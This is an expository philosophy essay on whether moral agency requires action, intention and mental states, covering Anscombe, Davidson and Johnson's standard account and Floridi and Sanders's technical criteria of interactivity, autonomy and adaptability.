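# Does moral agency depend on action, intention and mental states, or can it be defined in technical terms?

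## What is a moral agent, and what would it mean to define one in technical terms?

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be morally right or wrong. Adult humans are the usual example, and philosophers have mostly held that they qualify because they have minds, which allow them to act, to intend what they do, and to answer for it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition that leaves out minds and uses only the terms computer scientists use to describe machines. Critics replied that such a definition describes something other than moral agency.

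A woman in hospital could die of the same morphine overdose in three ways. In the first, a nurse wants her dead and injects ten times the prescribed amount. In the second, a nurse injects the prescribed volume, but the manufacturer has filled the vial with a solution ten times stronger than the label states, and no check available to the nurse would have revealed this. In the third, nobody else is in the room, and a software fault makes an automatic infusion pump deliver the tenfold dose. The drug, the amount and the death are the same in each case, but most people would call the first a murder, the second an accident and the third a malfunction. Much of the vocabulary of moral agency serves to mark these differences.

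The woman who dies is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong or benefit, whether or not it can act. Infants are also moral patients, and on many views so are animals, though neither are moral agents. Philosophers disagree about how the two classes relate. Kant held that all and only moral agents are moral patients, whereas philosophers of animals and the environment count many patients that are not agents. Agents that cannot be wronged or benefited are hard to find outside theology. The dispute over technical definitions is about who can do wrong, so a person could accept that a pump does wrong without thinking that anyone could wrong a pump.

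Both nurses perform an action, which is something an agent does for a reason, rather than a movement or event that merely happens. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives the example of John, who drinks some milk and also blinks. John drank because he feared he was dehydrating and believed milk would quench his thirst, whereas he blinked because he had sand in his eye. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), says more generally that all behaviour has causes, but only action can also be explained by the agent's reasons.

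On this view, the pump's delivery of the dose is the same kind of event as the blink, because faulty code fully explains it. An engineer might say that the pump "thought" the patient weighed 700 kilograms, but Johnson regards such talk as metaphor. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether she is right.

The mistaken nurse injected the drug for a reason, to relieve pain, so injecting it was an action. He also killed the patient by injecting it, but he had no reason to kill her and did not know he was doing so. The same movement of the hand can therefore be intentional under one description, such as injecting the drug, and unintentional under another, such as killing the patient.

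A person is responsible for an action when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions for responsibility: the person made a causal contribution to the event, was able to know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose how to act. The murderous nurse meets all three. The mistaken nurse fails the knowledge condition because he could not have found out what was in the vial, so people excuse him. He is still a moral agent, because it made sense to ask whether he was to blame. Most people would not ask that about the pump, though they might ask it about the programmer, or about the hospital if it had put off an update. The ordinary concept of a moral agent therefore includes both nurses, guilty or innocent, and excludes the pump.

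According to Brey, philosophy has no generally agreed definition of "moral agent", but some features recur. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for its actions. The expectation is normative, in that people think an adult who finds a wallet ought to hand it in, whether or not they predict that the adult will. This standard excludes young children, animals, adults who cannot tell right from wrong, and simple machines such as pumps.

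Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote a more compact definition from Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009). Himma defines a moral agent as an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the paradigm cases. This definition also depends on mental states, because he counts something as an agent only if it can have intentional mental states that lead to action.

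Both definitions require more than the basic idea of a moral agent as a being whose conduct can be right or wrong. That idea does not specify what must happen inside the being, or whether it must be able to answer for what it does. What Johnson calls the standard account requires that mental states, including an intention, cause or explain the being's action. She divides the account into five conditions and thinks that computers meet four. Its defenders usually also hold that only beings that can answer for their conduct are moral agents.

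### Intentionality and intention

"Intentionality" and "intention" are often confused in this literature. Intentionality is the property of being about something. For example, a belief that the vial holds ten milligrams is about the vial. An intention is the state of meaning to do something. Intentions have intentionality because they are about the intended act, but so do beliefs, fears and perceptions, which are not intentions. The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion because it corresponds to both nouns. An "intentional state" is any state that is about something, while an "intentional killing" is a killing that somebody meant to commit.

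The mistaken nurse has intentional states about the vial, the label and the patient's pain. He also has an intention to relieve the pain, but no intention to kill. He had intentional states when he killed the patient, but it doesn't follow that he killed her intentionally.

The same mistake is easier to make about machines. The pump's memory holds a number, and we naturally say it stands for a flow rate. If it does, something in the pump is about something else, so the pump has intentionality of a sort, but we can't infer from this whether the pump intends to deliver the drug.

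Johnson's position depends on distinguishing intentionality from what she calls "intendings to act", and it would seem contradictory to a reader who treated the two as synonyms. She holds that computer systems have intentionality, which their designers put into them by making them respond in certain ways to certain inputs. A search engine has it, and a landmine has a crude form of it. She denies that any of these things has intendings to act.

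Her use of the word is also disputable. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a stricter definition that ties aboutness to conscious states, and under that definition a landmine has no aboutness.

Johnson's own earlier work illustrates how much can depend on the distinction. Brey describes a 2004 paper in which she and Thomas Powers held that agency requires causal influence and intentionality but no mind. On that view, a speed bump is a moral agent and a pothole is not. Both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is directed at cars, because somebody designed it to slow them, and it enforces a moral rule in doing so. By 2006, Johnson still thought that artefacts such as landmines and speed bumps have intentionality, but she argued that they are not moral agents because they have no mental states and form no intentions.

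### Four things a technical definition could be

A technical vocabulary here includes only terms for things like states, inputs, outputs and the rules that take a system from one state to the next. An engineer could describe everything the pump does in these terms. "Reducing" moral agency to such a vocabulary can mean at least four things.

Defining a term can mean analyzing it, or stating what the word already means. "A widow is a woman whose spouse has died and who has not remarried" is an attempt at such a definition. English speakers can test it by thinking of cases, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Himma makes a claim of this kind when he calls accountability "central to the meaning" of moral agency. A technical definition offered as an analysis would have to agree with what competent speakers say about the two nurses and the pump, and about harder cases such as a ten-year-old.

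Chemists discovered that water is H2O by investigating the substance, not by analysing the word "water", which people had used competently for thousands of years without knowing what water was. Similarly, one could claim that being a moral agent is the same thing as having a certain organisation of states and transitions, whatever speakers associate with the phrase. This claim would also need support from investigation, such as evidence that this organisation accounts for what moral agents can do and other things cannot. Adult humans can serve as agreed samples of moral agents, but they have many things in common, including minds and transition rules, and the samples alone do not settle which of these matters. Chemists did not face this difficulty, since they could start from samples that everyone agreed were water.

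In 2006 astronomers replaced the concept of a planet with a more exact one that excluded Pluto. They had found other bodies of about Pluto's size, and the old concept did not settle whether those were planets. The astronomers were changing the concept, not reporting how people used the word or announcing a discovery about what planets had been all along. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. The new concept should serve the purposes of the old one, so the test is how useful it is. Brey describes a group of philosophers who want to replace the existing concept of moral agency with one that covers artefacts in general, even knives and bridges. Most of them defend the new concept as practical rather than as a truer account of what agents are. Brey accepts that usefulness is the right sort of test, and he asks whether the new concept helps people notice important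 things they had overlooked and whether it hides other things that matter.

Stipulation is the least ambitious of the four. A contract may stipulate that "the Seller" means a particular company in Leeds, and nobody can object that the word means something else. Tolmeijer and colleagues, in their survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, find that the word "agent" is open to debate, so they call any machine with some ethical theory implemented in it an "ethical machine". A stipulation can be confusing or inconvenient, but it can hardly be false. The danger is that people slip back into the word's old associations. A hospital committee that agrees to call the pump a "moral agent" in an incident report may stop asking about the programmer's role.

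An objection to one of these kinds of definition may not apply to the others. Suppose a definition classes an infusion pump as a moral agent, and somebody objects that no ordinary speaker would call it one. If the definition is an analysis, this objection is close to decisive. If it is a stipulation, the objection is irrelevant. Somebody who claims an identity can answer that people have often been wrong about which things their words apply to, and somebody who proposes a replacement can admit the mismatch as a drawback and ask what benefits the new definition brings.

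Another possible objection is that the new concept can't be used to distinguish the nurse who commits murder from the one who makes a mistake. This is a serious problem if the new concept is meant to replace the old one and people used the old one to make that distinction. It doesn't matter if engineers adopt the new definition only for auditing pump software.

### The dispute in outline

The idea of non-human moral agents is old, and Miller and Larson (2005), in *Angels and artifacts*, recall earlier discussions of gods and angels. According to Brey, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser were the first to propose, in 2000, that machines capable of autonomous behaviour and intelligent information processing can be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders developed the view in 2004, arguing for a "mind-less morality" in which software, animals and organisations can all be moral agents, although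 they reserved responsibility for agents with the right intentional states. That same year Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, observed that whether computers can be autonomous moral agents depends on "many explicit and implicit definitions". Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but never act alone, because designers and users are always involved in what they do. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, returned to Floridi and Sanders's work and argued against separating computer systems from the people who make and use them. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, have since revived the question. Computer scientists had long called their programs agents in a different sense from philosophers of action, but it is less obvious that the philosophers' sense does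 not apply to these models.

It is not clear which of the four kinds of definition Floridi and Sanders were offering. They write of clarifying the concept of an agent, which sounds like analysis. But they also describe extending the class of moral agents to artificial ones as a "cost" of their approach, and a report of existing usage would hardly extend the class. Miller and Larson read them as redefining moral agency. Tolmeijer and colleagues read them similarly, contrasting Himma's attempt at a general definition with Floridi and Sanders's proposal to change the current one. Yet Floridi and Sanders present their concept as a complement to the traditional approach, with particular scope in computer ethics, which could fit a stipulation for one discipline. A critic who settles on one of these readings too early may refute a claim that Floridi and Sanders did not make.

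## Why should moral agency require action, intention and mental states?

Defenders of the standard account can argue for it from three premises:

1. Only actions can be morally right or wrong.
2. An event is an action only if somebody did it intentionally under at least one description.
3. Somebody does a thing intentionally only if their beliefs, desires and intentions explain it.

It follows that a thing without beliefs, desires or intentions never does anything right or wrong, and so is not a moral agent. The infusion pump that delivered the fatal dose of morphine would be no more capable of wrongdoing than a falling branch.

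The first premise fits most of what people say about wrongdoing. People don't think an earthquake does wrong, even when it is a disaster. John might do wrong by drinking the milk if a hungry child needed it, but not by blinking. A person can also do wrong by doing nothing, as when a doctor watches a patient choke. Donald Davidson counts such intentional omissions as actions in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers he began publishing in 1963. The other two premises come from the philosophy of action, and their modern versions come mainly from Davidson and from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

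### Anscombe's question "Why?"

People talk about intention in three ways. They say that someone intends to do something later, did something intentionally, or did one thing with the intention of achieving another. Anscombe approached these through a question that one person can ask another, because she thought that looking inward would not explain any of them. In the definition that O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, intentional actions are those about which one can properly ask "Why?" as a request for the person's reason for acting.

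This definition would be circular if "reason for acting" already meant "reason for doing something intentionally", so Anscombe identified the relevant sense of "Why?" by the range of answers people give. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause but no reason. "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason, even though it refers to the past rather than a further goal. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question. A person rejects it by saying "I did not know I was doing that", or by saying that the movement was involuntary, like a muscle jerk when falling asleep.

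Applying the question to the mistaken nurse gives the expected verdict that he injected the morphine intentionally but didn't kill the patient intentionally. He could say why he was injecting morphine, but if someone asked why he was killing the patient, he would say that he didn't know he was.

Anscombe's example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. If he means to poison them, each description gives the intention behind the one before it, so he would give them in that order if somebody kept asking him "Why?" Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that the man plans in the opposite order, from the end he wants to the means available to him.

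Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional attributes to it an extra feature that it has at the time. On her view, "intentional" refers to a way of describing events that involves the agent's reasons. It would therefore be a mistake to decide whether a man is pumping water intentionally by looking for an event inside him just before his arm moves.

### Davidson's causes

Many philosophers of the period went further and held that reasons could not be causes. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

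Davidson argued that a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that the action is of that kind. A pro attitude can be anything from a lifelong moral principle to a sudden urge. He called the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason". In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

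Anscombe could accept much of this, but Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. He pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose that you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to spare him the pain, and you also want him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, but there is a fact about which one you acted on. You might be wrong about that fact, and it affects what other people should think of you. Davidson thought that the desire you acted on is the one that caused you to act, and that nobody had offered another satisfactory account of the word "because" in "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain". His argument relies on the lack of alternatives, so a plausible alternative would weaken it.

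One objection was that causes require laws, and we have no law that predicts what a threatened man will do. Davidson replied that we can know that one event caused another without being able to state a law in the words we use to describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws that connect reasons with actions might be neurological, chemical or physical. If Davidson is right, a complete physical description of the murderous nurse could cover every cause of her movement without using the concept of a reason.

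The second premise comes from a later paper, "Agency" (1971), in which Davidson proposed that a person is the agent of an act if what they do is intentional under some description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras. He does not intentionally kill Polonius, but the man is Polonius, so Hamlet is still the agent of Polonius's death. Someone who spills coffee on purpose, thinking it is tea, is also an agent, but someone who spills it because you jiggle their hand is not.

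Davidson noticed that once a person has done one thing intentionally, we also credit the person with its effects. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was one of the causes. We do say that the ball broke it, but Davidson took this to be short for "the ball's motion caused the breakage". On his view, "the pump killed her" would likewise be short for "the pump's delivery of the dose caused her death", and would not make the pump an agent.

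### Where they disagree

Anscombe and Davidson agree that one act has many descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. They disagree about what an intention is. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that Anscombe sees an intention as a part or aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. In 1963 Davidson did not think that an intention was a separate state either, but thought that talk of "the intention with which" somebody acted redescribed the action in terms of its primary reason.

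Davidson later changed his mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains why. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Since she has not yet done anything, her intention cannot be an aspect of what she is doing. If there is a state of intending in this case, there is no reason to deny that the same state is present when she writes the review. Most philosophers have followed Davidson. Some of Anscombe's followers reply that a person who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little progress she has made. The encyclopedia's counterexample is someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. He still intends to walk the shortest route, but it is hard to see how he can be on the way to doing so.

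In describing the standard account, Johnson treats an intention as an internal mental state that causes behaviour, which is close to Davidson's later view. Anscombe supports the requirement of intention but not the view that an intention is an inner cause, so refuting that view would not refute her position.

The difference also affects what one would look for in a machine. A follower of Davidson would ask whether the machine has beliefs and desires that cause its output. A follower of Anscombe would ask whether the question "Why?" applies to what it does, which is harder to dismiss for a program that produces reasons on request than for the infusion pump. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) cite both philosophers in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, where they doubt that "AI agents", programs that make and carry out plans, have agency in the philosophical sense. They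 doubt it because such programs are not known to have mental states as philosophers have discussed them, which is Davidson's test more than Anscombe's.

Some philosophers think that action does not require intention. An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the purposeful activity of a spider, an example from Harry Frankfurt, on a lower level than intentional action. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, the entry that replaced it, observe that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire does not. If the spider acts without intending anything, the second premise is false as a general claim about action. Defenders of the standard account could reply that only intentional actions are right or wrong, which would still exclude the spider. But they could no longer exclude a machine just by saying that it does not act.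 They would have to explain why moral judgement should be limited to intentional action.

### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson takes her conditions from contemporary action theory. For behaviour to count as action, and so as something open to moral evaluation, she requires the following:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them is an intending to act.
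2. The agent does something outwardly, by moving its body in some way.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, and the movement is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, which the action can harm or help.

The fifth condition seems too strict, since a man who fires at someone and misses has still done wrong. But the dispute about computers does not depend on it, because Johnson thinks that computers can meet all the last four conditions. A computer is a physical thing, and changes in its internal states cause outward events, such as sounds or changes in other machines. Some of these events affect moral patients, as in her example of a signal from a computer that turns off a life-support machine.

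Johnson thinks we distinguish "internal" from "outward" states in roughly the same way for computers and for people, so the distinction poses no special difficulty for either. She recognises that it can be challenged because a computer's states are all physical, but brain states are physical too, and we still call them internal.

In her view, computers fail the first condition for two reasons. They have no mental states, and people who say otherwise are stretching the word "mental". Even if we construed their states as mental, none would be an intending to act, because an intending to act comes from the agent's freedom.

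Johnson explains the second reason with a story about two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun within reach. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger, but Jack does not shoot. According to Johnson, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and this difference is connected to their freedom, in that John chose to pick up the gun.

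The story makes it plausible that an intention is more than a belief and a desire, since people often want something and believe they could get it without having decided to do anything about it. But it is much less clear that the additional element must be freedom in Johnson's sense. Two men with the same beliefs and desires about Mary might still differ in temperament, or in how they feel about prison, and either difference could explain why only one of them decided to shoot. Johnson would have to rule out every such difference to show that freedom is the only explanation.

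### Must an intention come from freedom?

Johnson's idea of freedom is incompatible with determinism. She admits that it is "somewhat mysterious" how human behaviour can be non-deterministic, but she thinks that morality and accountability make sense only because it is.

Johnson considers the objection that some computers are non-deterministic too, such as neural networks, which learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether such systems are non-deterministic in the way humans are, or whether the two are alike in the respect that matters morally. This is a reason to suspend judgement, but it does not support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents.

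A compatibilist, who holds that freedom and determinism can both be true, would reject her starting point. Davidson's 1963 paper ends with such a reply. A. I. Melden had argued that if desires caused people's conduct, each person would be a helpless victim of what happened in and to them. Davidson asked why a cause should have this effect, and suspected that people imagine a causer behind every cause. On that assumption, if I caused my action, something must have caused me to cause it, and so on without end, and if I did not cause it, I am a victim. Davidson replied that some causes have no agent behind them, including states of a person that are reasons as well as causes. An action that such states cause can be free and intentional.

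John's case fits this reply. He shot Mary because he wanted to stop her, believed that shooting her would do it and intended to shoot. If another man had seized his hand and squeezed his finger against the trigger, John's reasons would have played no part. The compatibilist can tell these cases apart without deciding whether the universe is deterministic. Indeterminism is also unlikely to help Johnson. If nothing about John and Jack explained why only one of them formed the intention, the shooting would look more like bad luck than John's choice.

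Incompatibilists reply that John's wants and beliefs have causes of their own, and that if determinism is true, these causes reach back to a time before he was born. He had no control over them then, and it is not obvious how he acquired control later. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

The standard account does not depend on settling the debate over free will and determinism. Brey reports that philosophers usually take moral responsibility to presuppose free will, and compatibilists can agree, because they think people have free will whether or not determinism is true. They can keep all five of Johnson's conditions and reject only her explanation of where intentions come from. Without that explanation, however, Johnson has no argument that a computer could never have an intention. She also claims that computers lack mental states, which Himma supports on the ground that agency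 requires consciousness, but that claim needs a separate defence.

Compatibilism does not by itself define agency in neutral causal terms. In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for free, intentional action. By 1973 he had concluded that freedom to act is a causal power, but that nobody can define it without the notion of intention. One difficulty is that a belief and a desire can cause, by an accidental route, the movement they would justify, and the person then does not act intentionally.

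### Excuses and degrees of fault

Everyday excuses support the standard account better than Johnson's view of freedom does. Davidson's examples give three versions of how a naval officer sinks the *Bismarck*. In the first, he aims a torpedo at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz*. In the second, he presses a button that he thinks will summon a steward with a cup of tea, but it fires the torpedo. In the third, a wave knocks him off balance and he falls against the button.

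According to Davidson, the officer counts as having sunk the *Bismarck* in the first two versions because he was doing something intentionally, whether he meant to sink a ship or to get some tea. In the third version he is not the agent. There are therefore two kinds of excuse. An officer who says "I thought it was the bell" admits that he did something but denies that he meant to sink anything, whereas one who says "I fell" denies that he did anything.

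Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their own laws, sets out four levels of fault. A driver who runs over and kills a pedestrian could be at any of these levels, even if the car moved in the same way each time. He may have wanted to kill her. He may have had some other purpose, such as getting away from the police, and known that he would almost certainly kill her. He may have been aware of a serious risk and ignored it. Or he may have failed to notice a risk that a reasonable driver would have noticed. Under the Code, the first two are ordinarily murder, the third is manslaughter and the fourth is negligent homicide.

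The law does not always require a guilty mind. In some places, a person may be convicted of an offence such as selling alcohol to a minor without being at fault. Lawyers call this strict liability, and legislators mostly keep it for minor or regulatory offences. Many people find it unfair when the penalties are severe, which suggests that they see it as an exception to the normal basis of blame.

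Courts and ordinary people judge two acts differently when the mental states behind them differ, even if the movement and the harm are the same. We would expect this if mental states mattered in themselves, so these judgments are stronger evidence that moral agency requires mental states than the mere fact that all familiar moral agents have minds.

But the evidence concerns blame more directly than wrongness. We excuse the mistaken nurse, and excusing someone normally implies that something went wrong. Some philosophers would say that he did the wrong thing but is not to blame for it, others that he did nothing wrong because he acted reasonably on what he knew. If the first view is correct, an act can be wrong even though nobody intended the harm, and the practice of excusing people shows only that blame depends on intention. Somebody who thinks that a moral agent is just anything whose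 conduct can be right or wrong, whether or not it can be held responsible, could accept every legal distinction above and still call the pump a moral agent.

A defender of the standard account can reply that the nurse did at least intend to inject her, and that whenever people are tempted to speak of blameless wrongdoing, somebody was trying to do something. This is true of the usual examples, but it doesn't show that the wrongness depends on the trying.

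Cases of foreseen harm show that the intention required for blame need not be an intention to cause the harm. Suppose that Anscombe's man was doing his job when he learned that the water was poisonous, and he kept pumping. He says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this answer does not make an action intentional, so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as poisoning them intentionally without intending to. He is to blame on either description. The standard account can allow for this, because he intended to pump and knew what the pumping would do.

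### Negligence

Negligence is harder for the account to explain, because a negligent person neither intends the harm nor foresees it. Suppose the manufacturer had printed a warning about the new strength on the vial, and the nurse had injected the drug without reading it. People would blame him, perhaps severely, though he did not want to harm the patient or know that he would.

Johnson writes that we do not hold individuals responsible for behaviour they did not intend, or for consequences of intentional behaviour that they could not foresee. Neither exception covers the careless nurse, who intended to inject the drug and could have foreseen the result by reading the label. *Anscombe's Intention*, a God and the Good Life teaching page on Anscombe's book, makes a similar point with the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball and unintentionally breaks a window. Whether to hold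 that person responsible depends in part on whether they knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

Forgetting is a harder case. Suppose a nurse is chatting to a colleague at midnight and forgets to give a patient an antibiotic, and the patient dies. The chatting was intentional, but it did not kill the patient, and the nurse never decided to leave out the dose. We seem to blame her for something that was not intentional under any description. If so, the argument's three starting premises cannot all be true as stated.

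One response is to trace the nurse's fault back to an earlier choice, such as deciding not to set an alarm or going out drinking before her shift. But there isn't always such a choice. She may have followed her usual routine, which had always worked, and simply forgotten.

A better response is to weaken the account, so that it requires a moral agent to be able to form intentions and act on them, but not to meet Johnson's conditions in every event we evaluate. "She should have remembered" makes sense only if the nurse could have remembered and, as a result, given the antibiotic. We do not say this of a baby, or of a nurse who was unconscious at midnight after a sudden stroke. Negligence therefore seems to presuppose the ability to form intentions and act on them, even if the agent formed no relevant intention on that occasion.

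The infusion pump does not meet the revised condition merely because we can say that it should have done something. An engineer who says that the pump's alarm should have sounded means that it would have sounded if it had been working properly, and the remedy is to repair it. When the ward sister tells the forgetful nurse that she should have remembered, she is criticising the nurse, and she expects her to see the point and take more care. A sceptic could object that this only describes how we respond to people and machines, and that we might respond differently to a machine that took in criticism and changed its behaviour. To answer this, the defender has to explain what seeing the point of a criticism involves beyond changing one's behaviour after receiving it.

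### Inseparable, or only found together?

The claim that moral agency requires mental states can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, every being that people have confidently called a moral agent has had beliefs, desires and intentions. This is true if we leave aside disputed cases such as companies, but it is a generalisation about the agents we have met so far. It gives us a reason to doubt that something without a mind could be a moral agent, but it doesn't rule that out.

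On the strong reading, having mental states is part of what "moral agency" means. A person who said that something without any mental states had done wrong would be misunderstanding the word "wrong" or using it in a new sense. If this is right, no discovery about machines could show that one without mental states is a moral agent.

Johnson seems to rely on both readings. She writes that "the presumption has always been" that the internal states behind an action are mental states, which is a remark about the history of the idea. She also makes the stronger claim that moral agency is impossible where a reason explanation is impossible, but the history does not establish this.

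Anscombe comes closer to arguing for the strong claim. She held that many ordinary descriptions of what people do, such as "building a house" or "writing on the blackboard", already use the concept of human action, which she had defined by the question "Why?". A viewer with no idea of people's reasons could watch a recording of every movement a man makes while paying his gas bill and still not know what he was doing. If descriptions of wrongs are like this, a description that leaves out the agent's reasons no longer describes a wrong.

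Some wrongs require beliefs and intentions by definition. To lie, a person has to say something they believe to be false, intending to deceive someone. A thing without beliefs or intentions therefore cannot lie, even if it produces false sentences. For the same reason, it cannot break a promise in bad faith or betray a friend.

Unlike "lie", the word "kill" implies nothing about state of mind, so it applies equally to nurses, infusion pumps and avalanches. Most people would find it odd to say that a pump acted wrongly when it killed a patient, but this is not a contradiction in the way that "it lied, but it had no beliefs" is.

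## How did Floridi and Sanders define moral agency without a mind?

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can do things that cause moral good or evil, whatever its state of mind. Avalanches also kill people, so the definition depends mostly on what counts as an agent. They needed an account of agents that excludes avalanches without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and they took its vocabulary from computer science. Floridi later restated their 2004 account on his own, with longer explanations and worked examples.

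### Observables and levels of abstraction

Floridi asks the reader to imagine overhearing three people discuss an object. Anne, a collector and potential buyer, says it has an anti-theft device, has had only one owner and is kept in a garage when not in use. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine is not the original, the leather is very worn and the body was recently repainted. Carole, an economist, says the old engine consumed too much, spare parts are expensive and the market value is stable. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane.

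Anne describes the object as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic would and Carole as an insurer would. Their descriptions are compatible because each person considers different features. Floridi calls each of these viewpoints a level of abstraction.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, build the exact definition from typed variables. A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it can take. For an infusion pump, the variable *r* might take any whole number from 0 to 999. A typed variable becomes an observable when somebody states which feature of the system it represents, for example that *r* is the flow rate in millilitres per hour. In their own example, researchers in Oxford and Rome use the same typed variable, *h*, for a person's height, but they have different observables because one measures it in feet and the other in metres.

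A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables with at least one member. Anne's might contain observables for security, storage and ownership history. Analysing a system at a given level produces a description that Floridi and Sanders call a model.

One level can include another. If Delia joins the conversation and considers everything that Anne and Ben consider, her level is lower, or more concrete, than Anne's. A lower level gives more information, but the best level depends on the purpose. Somebody tasting a wine needs observables for acidity and colour, whereas somebody ordering it needs the price, the supplier and the quantity.

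The choice of level also affects how a system seems to behave. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column appears to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece seems random because the observer cannot see the rows.

Floridi thinks that people have failed to agree on what an agent is because they look for a definition that holds at every level. He prefers the approach Alan Turing took to intelligence in 1950. Turing limited what a judge could observe to a conversation through a computer interface, then stated what a machine had to do to pass. Floridi and Sanders compare this to a driving test, which society relies on instead of defining an acceptable driver by eyesight, reaction time and experience. Floridi therefore calls his account of agents an "effective characterisation" rather than a definition.

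He denies that an analysis is acceptable just because it names its level. We can compare two analyses fairly if they use the same level, and we can rank sets of levels by how informative and coherent they are, how much they explain, and how well they fit the data.

### States and transitions

The theory describes change in an agent as transitions between states. At a given level, a system's state consists of the values of its observables at a particular moment. If we observe only whether the infusion pump is running and how much morphine it contains, one possible state is "running, 40 millilitres left" and another is "stopped, 40 millilitres left". A transition takes the system from one state to another, and a transition system is a non-empty set of states and the transitions between them.

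Mathematically, each transition is a relation on the set of states. It contains the pair (*s*, *t*) if it can take the system from state *s* to state *t*. If it also contains (*s*, *u*), the transition is non-deterministic, because we cannot tell from *s* alone whether *t* or *u* comes next. Floridi expects this to be typical, since a level usually leaves out some of the observables that would determine the next state, as in the chess example.

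A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and internal if it does neither. When a nurse presses the pump's stop button, the transition is external. But whether a transition is internal or external also depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose you observe a car's speed but not the time, fuel consumption or accelerator position. When the car speeds up to 60 miles per hour, you see an internal transition, because you observe no input or output. If you could also see the driver pressing the accelerator, the transition would be external.

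### The three criteria

Floridi begins with a very abstract level, at which a human being called Jan is an agent if Jan is a system in an environment and starts some change in it, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. An earthquake does this too. Since he thinks that earthquakes can hardly count as agents, he concludes that this level leaves out too much, and he adds three criteria:

1. **Interactivity.** The agent and its environment can act on each other. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders describe this as responding to a stimulus by changing state.
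2. **Autonomy.** The agent can change its state without direct response to interaction. In other words, it can perform internal transitions, so it must have at least two states.
3. **Adaptability.** The agent's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state. To an observer at that level, it may appear to learn from experience.

For autonomy, Floridi and Sanders require only that some changes of state are not direct responses to input. This is much weaker than autonomy in the usual sense of self-government, where a person decides how to live and can reconsider the principles they live by. An infusion pump meets the criterion by starting a dose at midnight on its own timer. If a hospital computer signalled the pump to start, and we could observe the signal, starting the dose would be a response to input and would not show autonomy.

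The pump with a timer is also interactive, since nurses can change its settings and it delivers drugs to patients. But it follows the same program however many patients it treats, so it is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. Johnson also denies that such a pump is an agent, but because it has no intentions. If a pump revised its dosing rules according to how earlier patients had responded, Floridi and Sanders could count it as an agent, while Johnson would still say that it intended nothing.

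Observers at different levels can disagree about whether an object is an agent because they observe different features of it. One of Floridi's examples is SmartPaint, which looks like normal paint but changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to fracture the structure beneath it. If we observe only the electrical properties, they seem to change by themselves, so the paint counts as autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive. If we also observe the vibrations, Floridi counts the paint as an agent because it adapts to them. If we also know how the paint works, we can see that the vibrations directly determine the electrical changes, and the paint no longer counts as an agent.

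Floridi says that most things are not agents at any level, and gives the example of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. A rock is interactive if we watch it long enough to see it erode, but to be an agent it would also have to be autonomous and adaptive.

A pendulum is harder to classify. According to Floridi and Sanders, it appears autonomous if we ignore gravity and air resistance, becomes adaptive if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also observe the whistling sound it makes. They do not say whether it is still autonomous at that last level. If it is, it meets all three criteria.

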